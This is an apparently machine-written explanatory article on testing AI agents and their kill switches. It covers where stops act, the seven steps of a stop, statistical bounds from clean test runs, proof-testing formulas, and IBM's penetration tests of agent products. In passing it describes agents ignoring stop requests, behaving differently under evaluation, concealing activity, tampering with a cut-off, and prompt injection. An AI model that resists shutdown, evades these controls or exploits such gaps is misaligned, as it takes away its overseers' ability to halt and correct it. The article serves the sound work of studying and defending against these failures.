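# Penetration testing and stress testing of AI agents and their kill switches: what such tests can and cannot establish

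## Agents, kill switches and the tests applied to them

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools that let it take actions such as editing files, sending messages, making purchases or starting other programs. A kill switch is any mechanism meant to halt an agent quickly, at any level from the software around the model to the power supply. Organisations that build or use agents attack their own agents to find weaknesses, put them under load and conflict to see what breaks, and trigger the kill switches to see whether the agents stop. Several kill-switch bills have been before the US Congress since the summer of 2026, and *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) summarises them.

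The phrase "kill switch" comes from machinery and fits AI only loosely. In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, Scientific American, September 2026), Mark Nitzberg, executive director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, says that a factory has one big switch that shuts off every machine. For AI, he says, the idea is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality". Much of the difficulty comes from how agents work.

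### The agent and its harness

A language model turns one piece of text into another. It becomes an agent when it is connected to a harness, the software that passes it messages, runs its tool calls and can stop it. The model has no direct contact with the outside world. *SkVM* (2026), a paper on making agent skills portable, describes a harness that registers the available tools, dispatches each call and controls how much of the conversation the model sees. For example, Anthropic's *Glossary* describes Claude Code, a widely used programming agent, as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

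The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) follows a typical cycle. It assembles the conversation so far, sends it to the model and reads the reply. If the reply asks for a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and repeats the cycle, compressing the history when it grows too long. If the reply is a finished answer, the loop ends. So the model's own output normally stops the agent, and any other stop has to come from the harness or something outside it.

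*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that "harness" has no single agreed definition. The word also names the software that runs and grades a test. In *What makes a harness a harness*, de Macedo (2026) proposes four conditions for an agent harness: a loop, an interface to tools, management of what enters the model's context, and at least one control that does not depend on whether the model follows instructions. A system that can only instruct its model to stop fails the last condition, so it is not a harness under this definition.

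Agents are harder to test than fixed programs, partly because their behaviour varies from run to run, while a conventional program usually gives the same output for the same input. One successful run is therefore weak evidence that the next will succeed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calculates that an agent with a 75% success rate on a task will succeed in all of three attempts only about 42% of the time.

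Agents also carry state. Each tool result shapes the next step, so an early mistake can compound, and a stop that works on a fresh agent may not work on one that is well into a job. Anthropic warns that when Claude Code compresses a long conversation, it may lose instructions that the user gave only in conversation, and an instruction to stop on request could be among them.

An agent's tools extend its effects to databases, mail servers and build systems that run on their own schedules. Some agents can also start others. The tools in *Agents' Last Exam* include commands to spawn, list, wait for and terminate sub-agents, and some harnesses run sub-agents concurrently. A tester may therefore face a group of agents whose membership changes during the test.

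The grading can go wrong too. On a benchmark problem about booking a flight, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy that served the customer better, but it failed the test as written. Anthropic also stresses that an evaluation of "an agent" always evaluates a model and a harness together. If either one changes, the old results may not apply.

### Where a kill switch can act

*AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 explainer by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), starts with industrial safety, where emergency systems halt a refinery or chemical plant when conditions become hazardous. For AI, it describes a range of "intervention levels", from hardware up to the software and communications through which an agent acts. Each level has an intervention owner, whoever has technical control of the switch, who need not be the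 AI's developer or owner. The intervention at every level can be narrowly targeted or broad.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University white paper about cutting electricity, arranges similar measures in order and names who would act at each step. The two accounts suggest six levels for an agent.

| Level | Who can act | Narrow use | Broad use, and what else it shuts down |
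|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | The organisation running the agent; sometimes the harness's vendor | End one request or session | End every agent session in a company, along with the work in progress |
| Credentials | The account's owner; the service that issued the credential | Revoke one access token | Suspend an account, including the people and programs that share it |
| Model | The developer or the cloud provider serving the model | Refuse one customer's calls | Withdraw the model from every customer and every product built on it |
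| Network | The operator or cloud provider; beyond them, transit providers and internet exchanges | Block one address | Disconnect a facility and every other service in it |
| Chip | The data-centre operator; for chips that need a licence to run, the licence's issuer | Disconnect one chip | Disable a whole class of chips, whatever they are computing |
| Data centre | Its operator; for grid power, the utility, grid operator or government | Shut down part of the site | Cut power to every tenant |

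Some of these switches exist as products. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from Salesforce's MuleSoft that combines the harness and credential levels. An operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials that the agent needs. MuleSoft says the order holds even against an evasive agent, a claim that needs to be tested. Chips that run only with a valid licence, by contrast, are a proposal that the Center for a New American Security made in 2024.

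A narrow shutdown order can have broad effects when the operator of the kill switch cannot limit the shutdown to the intended users. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality at scale, so the order in effect caused a global shutdown, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

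A blunter switch does not guarantee a halt either. Colgan and colleagues identify a way each switch on their ladder can fail. An agent may hold credentials that no human knows about. Copies of a model may be running on machines that its developer does not control. Cutting the grid connection may have no effect for hours because data centres have backup power, which kept sites running through two recent disconnections.

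### Stop requests, enforced stops and the steps of a stop

A stop request is a message telling the agent to stop. The harness adds it to the conversation, and the model reads it at its next turn. The agent complies if the model's reply ends the work instead of calling another tool. The request fails if the agent does not comply or the message comes too late. An enforced stop halts the agent from outside, for example by ending its process or revoking its credentials. It fails if it acts on the wrong target or misses part of the right one. Because the two kinds of stop fail for different reasons, good results on one are little evidence about the other.

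Some measures stop short of halting an agent. Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (2026), a draft specification, lists session isolation and quarantine separately from the kill switch. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that a kill switch is better understood as "an ecosystem of actions" that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system.

A complete stop has seven steps: detect, decide, issue, deliver, halt, confirm and clean up. Each can fail while the others work.

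Detection fails if the agent conceals its activity or if nobody is watching closely enough. Deciding whether to stop the agent is hard because someone may have to do it before all the information is in, and because stopping costs money. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that at a local level a cut-off switch is "probably technically trivial" but that the incentives to use one are poor.

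The person who orders a stop has to match the incident to a switch. Feldgoise and colleagues list what that person needs to know: where the incident originates, which measure would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that measure, how to reach them, and how to verify the result. The order also has to be genuine, because a false stop (a halt caused by a forged or mistaken stop request) can do serious damage if the agent was running something important.

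A stop request may fail to reach an agent. If a user's reply to a background session in Claude Code cannot be delivered, the software reports the error, saves the text and submits it as the next prompt when the session's process restarts, according to Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view*. This design is sensible for ordinary work, but a stop request would arrive late. Nitzberg suggested that each chip receive an authorising message every minute and stop operating when the message does not arrive. A broken channel would then cause a halt instead of preventing one, though some halts would be unwanted.

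A halt stops only actions that have not yet left the agent. Kelly, writing on the blog of the software vendor Waxell, notes that a tool call already sent to another system will complete, and a database write already in transit will go through. To confirm a halt, an operator has to check those systems rather than rely on the agent's own report. Anthropic makes the same distinction for evaluations in general: an agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

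Clean-up means withdrawing the agent's access and repairing what it changed. Claude Code saves checkpoints that let a user restore earlier versions of files, but these checkpoints do not track changes the agent made through shell commands.

### A coding agent with unfinished business

Suppose a developer has asked a coding agent to fix a fault in a payment program. The agent has started a sub-agent to rewrite the tests and queued a job on the company's build server that will publish the new version in twenty minutes. It also holds an access token for the code repository, valid until the evening. Both agents run in one session on the developer's machine, the model runs in its provider's cloud, and the build server has its own credentials. The developer sees that the fix is wrong and wants everything to stop.

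| Kind of stop | Main agent | Sub-agent | Queued job | Token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop request to the main agent | Stops if it complies | Continues unless the main agent ends it | Runs | Valid |
| Interrupt key | Current step stops; session stays open | Continues if in the background | Runs | Valid |
| Closing the terminal on a background session | Continues | Continues | Runs | Valid |
| Ending the session's process | Stops, but can resume later | Stops | Runs | Valid |
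| Revoking the token | Continues without the repository | Continues without the repository | Runs | Dead |
| Disconnecting the developer's machine | Stalls | Stalls | Runs | Valid |
| Withdrawing the model | Stalls unless the harness switches models | Stalls unless the harness switches models | Runs | Valid |
| Cutting power where the model runs | Stalls unless another site serves the model | Stalls unless another site serves the model | Runs, if the build server is elsewhere | Valid |

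Several of these entries are based on how Claude Code behaves. According to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, the escape key interrupts the current response or tool call, but killing background sub-agents takes a separate command. A background session keeps working after the terminal is closed because a separate supervisor process runs it. If a session's process has exited, the session restarts from where it left off when the user next replies or attaches. The entry on withdrawing the model is based on automatic retries that can switch to another model, which de Macedo lists among the optional parts of a harness. This feature is meant for reliability, but it could undo a model-level stop within seconds.

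None of the stops in the table halts everything. The queued job survives nearly all of them because by then it is an ordinary server job that no longer needs an AI model. To stop the release, the developer has to end the session, cancel the job on the build server and revoke the token, then check that each step worked. A drill that measured only whether the main agent stopped responding would count several of these stops as successes, even though the faulty payment program would still be released.

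### Four kinds of test

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system, within an agreed scope, to find weaknesses that an intruder could exploit. The practice took shape in the early 1970s, when the US military wanted to let users with different security clearances share one computer and had specialist teams try to break in first. A common attack on agents is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in what the agent reads, such as a web page or a file, to make it act against its user or operator. Testers usually work in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions from reaching other systems.

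Red teaming is a broader term for any organised attempt to act as an adversary against a plan, an institution or a machine. It comes from Cold War exercises in which a "red" side played the Soviet opponent. AI companies use it for most efforts to get a model to behave badly, whether or not they involve breaking into a system, and in practice it overlaps heavily with penetration testing.

A stress test applies load, faults, conflict or pressure beyond normal use to find where an agent fails, and it does not require an adversary. Engineers do the same when they load a component beyond its working limit. In a test of an agent, a tool might keep failing, two users might give contradictory orders, or the agent might face a deadline it cannot meet honestly.

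A stop drill is a rehearsal in which someone triggers a kill switch and measures the result. Process plants have long done this, calling it proof testing, because a shutdown valve that has stood open for years may stick when it has to close. Where a full closure would halt production, operators often move the valve only part of the way, which shows that it can move but not that it would shut tightly. Drills on AI systems involve the same compromise, since few operators will cut off a working data centre to test its kill switch.

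Testers can apply more than one of these tests to the same switch. A drill on the coding agent's token would measure how long revocation takes under light load. A stress test would revoke a thousand tokens at once while the identity service was failing. A penetration tester would look for a way to keep access after revocation, or to forge a revocation order and lock out the developers.

### Three claims a result can support

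The weakest claim is that a failure can occur. One documented case is enough to establish this, provided the fault lay in the system and not in the test. If a coding agent once kept working after a clear stop request, then such agents can do so, however many times they have stopped when asked.

A stronger claim is that the failure happens at a certain rate. The usual measure for attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden action. For stop requests, it is the non-compliance rate, the share of requests after which the agent does not stop. Both rates depend on the model, the harness, the task, the tester's choice of attacks or wording, and the number of trials. A 2% success rate for last year's attacks does not predict how often an attacker who has studied the system will succeed.

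The strongest claim is that the failure will not happen. Repeated success supports this claim only as far as the test's coverage extends, meaning the share of relevant attack routes, system states and failure types that the test exercises. Nobody can list all of these for an agent with a shell and an internet connection. An argument from mechanism can sometimes establish more than trials can. For example, ending a process works whatever the model would have written next, as long as nothing restarts it. This argument does not cover stop requests, because they depend on the model's behaviour. A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and this may change what it does. An agent that stops in every laboratory trial may therefore do so partly because it is being tested.

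## What a test result can prove in theory

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1972 that testing a program can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that his own essay allows an exception when a function has a finite set of inputs, because a tester can try them all. For example, a cut-off circuit that reads three yes-or-no signals has eight possible inputs, so eight tests show how it responds to each one.

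An agent's input is everything in its context, so no tester can try every possible input. A test that finds no failures can therefore support only the statistical claim that failures are probably rarer than some rate. That rate depends on how many trials the tester ran and whether they were independent.

### Tests that find no failures

Suppose an agent fails with probability p on each trial, the trials are independent, and n trials produce no failure. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. A high failure rate would make a clean run unlikely, so the tester looks for the rate at which its chance falls to 5%:

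(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The bound is about 3/n unless n is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

Drug-safety researchers call this the rule of three, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it when a trial finds no cases of a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. Thoroughness affects the bound, which doubles to about 6/n if a grader catches only half of an agent's failures.

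It is often unclear how many independent trials a test of an agent contains, whereas the number of patients in a clinical trial is usually clear. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recorded agent conversations. They used six wordings at ten points in each of 50 sessions recorded from real developers, which gave 3,000 responses per model. Four of the seven models complied every time. The upper bound on those models' rate of non-compliance depends on whether one counts each response or each session as a trial.

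| What counts as one trial | Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| One response | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| One recorded session | 50 | 5.8% |
| One wording of the request | 6 | 39% |

The 0.1% figure is right if responses from the same session are no more alike than responses from different sessions, and the 5.8% figure is right if the 60 responses in a session always all pass or all fail. Statisticians describe the cases in between with a correlation ρ that runs from 0 to 1. With m responses per session, n responses count as about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Even a ρ of 0.1 reduces 3,000 responses to about 435 and raises the bound to 0.7%. A test with no failures can't be used to estimate ρ, because the estimate depends on whether failures cluster within sessions.

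The 39% figure applies to a different risk, that the model would carry on if given some wording nobody tried. Testing six wordings provides very little evidence about that risk, however many times the researchers repeat each one.

A common way of calculating the uncertainty in a failure rate fails when a test finds no failures. Biyani and colleagues repeatedly draw whole tasks at random from their results and measure how much the failure rate varies. This accounts for the clustering when there are some failures, but when there are none, every draw gives a rate of zero. For one set of 300 responses, the method produced an interval from 0.0% to 0.0%. The formula above gives an upper bound of 1% if the 300 responses are treated as independent trials, and 5.8% if only the 50 tasks are.

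All of these bounds also assume that the trials resemble the situations in which people will use the agent. Evaluation awareness can break this assumption, and more trials of the same kind won't repair it. No finite test can put a bound on behaviour that changes once testing ends. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves this for an attacker who stays dormant until the tester has certified the system.

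When failures do occur, testers often want to know whether the rate has changed, which can take many more trials. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting a change half as large takes four times as many. In one of Singh's examples, distinguishing a 45% failure rate from a 46% one takes about 23,000 trials on average. A vendor therefore needs a very large test to show that a new version complies slightly more often.

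### An attacker who can retry

A failure rate per attempt means little until one knows how many attempts there will be. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which a little over 60,000 of 1.8 million attacks on agents succeeded, or about 3.3%. At that rate, an attacker would have a 28.5% chance of getting through at least once in 10 attempts and a 96.5% chance in 100.

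A clean test gives little assurance against a persistent attacker. If the true failure rate is at the 95% upper bound from n clean trials, another n attempts would produce at least one failure with 95% probability. So after 3,000 clean trials, an attacker could still be very likely to break the system within the next 3,000 attempts.

Real attempts are not independent, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low. The 3.3% is an average over many attackers, targets and goals. Suppose a certain attack always worked on 3.3% of targets and never on the rest. An attacker who repeated it 100 times against one randomly chosen target would still have only a 3.3% chance of succeeding even once. Smaller differences between targets have the same effect to a lesser degree. For a fixed average, they lower the chance that repeated attempts succeed.

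Attackers also learn, which has the opposite effect. They drop what fails, refine what nearly worked and reuse what has worked elsewhere. Zou and colleagues found that successful attacks often carried over to other models and tasks. Once someone has found such an attack, the success rate of earlier attempts doesn't predict whether the next one will succeed. Nearly all the agents Zou and colleagues tested broke their rules on most of the forbidden behaviours within 10 to 100 queries. The formula predicts failures in this range, but the agreement doesn't show that the attempts were independent.

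The same calculation applies to a stop request sent to many agents at once. If each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of ignoring the request, independently of the others, there is a 63% chance that at least one keeps running. If the agents run the same model and receive the same message, they may instead nearly all stop or nearly all continue. The expected number still running is one in both cases, but an operator can find and stop one agent far more easily than a thousand.

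### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A developer might test an agent on a thousand prompts and then release it to users who send millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures at the larger scale from the smaller test. Their method needs more information from each prompt than whether the agent passed or failed.

A prompt that produces a safe answer once might produce a harmful one on the thousandth try. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. They estimate it by sampling the model repeatedly or, with less computation, by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer. When a model handles many prompts, most of the danger comes from the few with the highest elicitation probabilities, so Jones and colleagues forecast how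 high those probabilities will get as the number of prompts grows.

They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. For many kinds of distribution, the theory of extreme values predicts a straight line at the top end:

log(share of prompts scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. To forecast the worst of n prompts, they find the score that one in n prompts should exceed and convert it back into a probability.

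As an invented example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in 10^6, and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10^4.5, or about one in 32,000. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, and if the trend holds, it will shrink by another quarter each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The worst prompt in 10,000 would then have a probability of about one in 2,400, and the worst in 100,000 about one in 340. A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would almost certainly have found nothing.

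If pᵢ is the chance that prompt i causes a failure, the chance of at least one failure across all n prompts is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when no single prompt is likely to cause a failure.

The forecasts were useful but rough. Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the worst case among 90,000, 86% came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, the figure was 72%, and 34% of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error. A simpler method that fitted a standard bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

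The researchers also tried the method on multiple-choice questions about self-preservation, such as whether a change is worth making if it would temporarily shut the model down. The forecasts held up there too, though the researchers caution that a model's answers may not match what it does in open-ended work.

The method assumes that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and that the test is large enough for its ten highest scores to lie on the straight part of the curve. It also assumes that attackers don't adapt to the model's answers. The researchers never checked a forecast across more than three orders of magnitude. Stop requests add a practical problem, because if every sampled response complies, there are no scores to fit. A tester would then need many more samples per prompt or access to the model's output probabilities.

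### A switch that waits between tests

An enforced stop usually goes unused for months, and faults can build up unnoticed in that time. For instance, an administrator might change a permission, or a new service might store credentials somewhere the revocation script doesn't check. Emergency valves in process plants have the same problem, and engineers there have a simple formula for it.

Let hidden faults arise at a constant rate λ, and suppose a test every T years finds and repairs all of them. At time t after a test, the chance that the device has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. It rises from zero just after one test to λT just before the next. On average, then, the device will fail to work when needed with probability

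PFD ≈ λT/2

where PFD stands for probability of failure on demand. Green and Bell (2017), in *Proof Testing*, give this derivation and then drop the assumption that a test finds everything. If a routine test every T₁ years finds a share C of the faults, and a full test every T₂ years finds the rest, the average becomes

PFD ≈ CλT₁/2 + (1 − C)λT₂/2

The second term soon becomes the larger one. Green and Bell consider a component that has one dangerous fault per 10 million hours and is tested yearly. If the test finds every fault, the average probability of failure on demand (PFD) stays at 0.00044. If it finds 90% of them, the average PFD reaches 0.00083 over ten years, and the missed faults account for more than half of that.

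*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes a valve that develops 0.016 dangerous faults a year. Engineers can close it fully only when the plant shuts down, every four years, so its probability of failing on demand (PFD) is 0.016 × 4 / 2 = 0.032. Moving it part of the way every three months would reveal a stuck valve or a faulty solenoid, which together account for 0.009 of the 0.016, and would lower the PFD to 0.015. Even hourly partial tests would not lower it below 0.014, because only a full closure reveals the remaining faults.

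Suppose the stop mechanism of the coding agent from the previous section develops a hidden fault once in ten years on average (λ = 0.1). A routine drill ends the session's process and would reveal 80% of possible faults. A full drill also cancels a job on the build server and revokes a live token.

| Drill schedule | From faults the routine drill finds | From faults only the full drill finds | Average failure on demand |
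|---|---|---|---|
| Full drill once a year, no routine drill | 4.0% | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| Routine drill weekly, full drill once a year | 0.08% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Routine drill hourly, full drill once a year | Almost 0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Routine drill weekly, full drill twice a year | 0.08% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

Running routine drills hourly instead of weekly means 168 times as many drills but barely lowers the failure rate, whereas one extra full drill a year nearly halves it.

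The formula fits software less well than valves because it describes parts that wear out at random. Faults in a stop mechanism tend to arrive with changes to the software around it, so a drill after every significant change may be more useful than one on a fixed date. A drill also can't restore a mechanism that never worked as intended. The formula is meant for devices that people need at most about once a year and test much more often than they need them.

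The failure rate λ is the least certain number. In one example, Green and Bell estimate it from 14 dangerous failures among 750 identical devices over ten years. Few operators of agents will have a comparable record, and coverage is just as hard to estimate. The calculation is still useful for comparing drill schedules, because the untested part sets a floor whatever the exact rate.

### Seven steps, backups and shared causes

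A stop works only if all seven of its steps work, from detection to clean-up. If the steps fail independently, the reliability of the whole stop is the product of their reliabilities. Seven steps that each work 99% of the time give 0.99^7, or 93.2%. To reach 99% overall, each step would have to work about 99.86% of the time. A single weak step can make the whole stop unreliable. If people decide in time on only 90% of occasions and the other six steps each work 99.9% of the time, the total is 89.5%. Measuring only the halt step, however precisely, therefore gives little information about how reliable the whole stop is.

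When steps share a cause of failure, the product of their success rates is wrong, and it can be too low or too high. If every step fails only when one network is down, and the network is down 1% of the time, the whole stop works 99% of the time, which is more often than the product suggests. But drills usually take place under normal conditions. Suppose that in one real emergency out of ten, the event that makes the stop necessary has also taken down the network that carries the order. Even if the steps otherwise work as well as they did in the drills, the stop succeeds at most 0.9 × 93.2%, or about 84%, of the time.

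Shared causes of failure are more consistently harmful when an operator relies on backups. An operator might have three ways to halt an agent (a stop request, ending the process and revoking its credentials), each of which fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million times. Suppose instead that half of each method's failures come from outages of a login service that the operator needs for all three. All three then fail together at least 0.5% of the time, or at least 5,000 times as often.

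Engineers who tried to make software safer by writing several versions of it learned that the system's reliability depends on whether the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider three versions of a program that vote on each output, so that the system fails only if at least two versions fail together. If each version fails with probability p of one in a million per run, and the failures are independent, the system fails with probability of about 3p², or three in a trillion, per run. At one run per second, that is about one chance in 100 million of a failure in an hour. Without the assumption of independence, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

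Butler and Finelli describe a well-known experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why this can happen even when the teams work entirely separately. Some inputs are harder than others, and an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail. A monitor built on the same model as the agent it watches may well fail on the same inputs as the agent.

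Testing each backup on its own does not show how often they fail together. Testing them together does, but it may take a very long time. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, the backups fail together a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent, yet a tester could run the system for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure.

A harmful task can also be a chain of steps, and multiplying the chances of passing each step understates the risk if the agent keeps its progress after a failure. Evaluators often split such a task into milestones, start the agent from a prepared state before each one, and record whether it gets past. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) ask what a record with no successes would show about an agent that tries many times. If the agent has a small chance p of passing each of k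 milestones and makes B attempts in all, its chance of finishing is roughly Bp^k when any failure sends it back to the start, and roughly (Bp)^k/k! when it keeps its progress. With four milestones, p = 0.1% and 100 attempts, the chance is about one in 10 billion if the agent has to start over and four in a million if it doesn't.

The same test results can therefore support very different claims. For example, an agent might fail ten times at each of four milestones, when the target is at most a 1% chance of completing the task, with 97.5% confidence. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that these results meet the target for at least 169 attempts if every failure erases all progress, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. An agent that saves its work to disk between sessions looks much more like the second case.

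The result depends on an assumption that the test doesn't check. In real use, the agent must be no more likely to pass a milestone than it was from the prepared state, whatever has happened so far. It isn't enough for this to hold on average. Suppose the agent passes both of two milestones when some hidden condition holds, and neither otherwise. If the condition holds in a fraction r of cases, separate tests of the milestones would each show a success rate of r, and multiplying those rates gives r² for passing both. The true probability is r, so with r = 1%, the product is too low by a factor of 100.

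### Why testing cannot certify very high reliability

Aviation and nuclear engineers ran into these limits decades ago, because regulators required very low failure rates. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini asked how much testing it would take to believe that a program meets such a target.

They use Bayesian reasoning, in which an observer starts with some belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. For an observer who starts with no information and then sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of a further t hours without one is

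t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so after 1,000 hours without failure there is only an even chance of another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer must already have watched a billion. An observer who starts out optimistic needs less testing, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that optimism. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that a program will probably run for a million must believe nearly the same thing before the test begins.

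Butler and Finelli reach the same conclusion by a more traditional method. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, they put the expected length of a test at 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years. Both figures are for a test that stops at the first failure, which would leave a great deal of statistical error.

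Fixing faults as tests reveal them improves reliability more and more slowly, because the frequent faults show up first and the rare ones remain. In data that Littlewood and Strigini present from a command and control system, the total running time at the 130th failure was nearly twelve times that at the 40th, but the average time between failures had risen less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and an organisation that replaces its agent's model every few months makes a much larger change each time.

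Nobody requires an agent's kill switch to fail less than once in a billion hours, but even much weaker requirements can be impractical to verify by testing. Littlewood and Strigini mention a British nuclear industry guideline against assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, showing that rate with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 independent stops without a failure, which would take 82 years at one drill a day.

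Stop orders are rare, so what matters is the failure rate per order, and testers can issue orders much faster than they arrive in practice. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system receiving one input a month could in theory meet the one-in-a-billion target after 16 days of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. They set this case aside because flight computers process many inputs every second. A kill switch is closer to the once-a-month system, at least for the parts that a tester can run automatically. But a full drill on a working system takes far longer than a tenth of a second, and it's hard to run thousands of them from realistic starting conditions.

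Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing had made very large simulated tests possible. With enough trials, the main doubts shift to the software that runs the test and the rule that decides whether the system passed. The doubt about the pass rule applies to tests of stop requests. Biyani and colleagues collected 63,000 responses, but they counted a message from the model as a stop, and they note that this doesn't establish that any process has shut down for good.

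Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify high reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. This is compatible with the position of Littlewood and Strigini, who complained in 2011 that people credited them with a fixed limit on measurable reliability, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had claimed only that each kind of evidence can demonstrate reliability up to some limit.

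### What proofs and good design can add

If the harness checks a stop flag before every tool call, and the code that does so is short, an engineer who can read that code can prove that no call leaves the harness once the flag is set. The proof covers every possible model output, including ones no tester would think of, but no such proof is available for a stop request.

A proof applies to a description of the system, though, and the system may differ from its description. This one assumes that every tool call passes through the harness and that nothing restarts the agent outside it. Littlewood and Strigini suggest putting a probability on such assumptions and supposing, to be safe, that the system fails whenever they are false:

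P(failure) ≤ P(failure if the assumptions hold) + P(the assumptions are false)

If a proof is flawless but there is a 2% chance that some tool bypasses the harness, the most one can claim is a failure rate of at most 2%. That bound is still useful, but looking for bypasses will improve it more than running the same drill again. Penetration testers are suited to this work because they can disprove the assumption that no tool bypasses the harness with a single example.

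Doubt about a reliability figure has a similar effect. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from an expert who is not certain of a claim about a system. Suppose the expert is 99% sure that a switch fails on no more than 0.1% of demands. In the worst case, if the expert is wrong, the switch never works. The chance of failure on the next demand could then be as high as 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1%. Nearly all of that comes from the expert's doubt, so halving the claimed failure rate would barely change it.

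A good track record is weaker evidence than people tend to think. If a development method has produced a sound system n times out of n, and we had no initial view of how good the method is, the probability that the next system will also be sound is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next system still has an 8% chance of being unsound. Even that figure assumes that the next project resembles the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between software projects.

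Good design can let the same evidence support stronger conclusions. Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting safety functions in simple subsystems that are as separate as possible from the rest of the system, which makes them easier to analyse and less likely to fail. For an agent, this favours a small cut-off mechanism outside the harness over a long list of instructions inside it.

In 2011 they added that proofs and careful engineering are evidence that a system contains no relevant fault at all. They called the probability that it contains none a "probability of perfection" and noted that this measure has particular advantages when two very different safeguards back each other up. Suppose an agent ignores a stop request 2% of the time, and there is a 5% chance that the cut-off behind it contains any fault. The chance that both fail on a given request is then at most 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1%.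 Multiplying is valid if both figures are right, because any fault in the cut-off is there before the request arrives, and a difficult request can't introduce one. The argument fails if the agent can tamper with the cut-off, because a fault may then appear exactly when the agent refuses to stop.

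## Penetration tests of agents in controlled settings

Researchers have mostly attacked open-source agents, because companies seldom let outsiders see how their products work. In 2025, however, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM Research ran penetration tests on two proprietary agent products. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes their work, from choosing the targets to talking with the developers afterwards.

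### From scope to retest

A test starts with rules on what the testers may attack, what access they get and what they must leave alone. One of the IBM team's targets was an assistant for GitHub, a site where programmers store code and report faults in posts called issues. When a developer tags an issue, one set of agents locates the fault and another writes a fix. The testers received the assistant's code and a diagram of its infrastructure, and they attacked a separate copy so that the live service would keep running. Their other target was a platform on which customers build their own agents. For that test, they excluded attacks in which a customer deliberately builds a malicious agent, because these would not reveal a flaw in the platform.

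The testers next write a threat model, which describes who might attack, what access they would start with and what they would want. For the GitHub assistant, the testers considered one attacker who could only read code and open issues, and another who could also change the code. Either might want to slip a flaw into someone else's software, steal private code or run programs on the machines that host the assistant.

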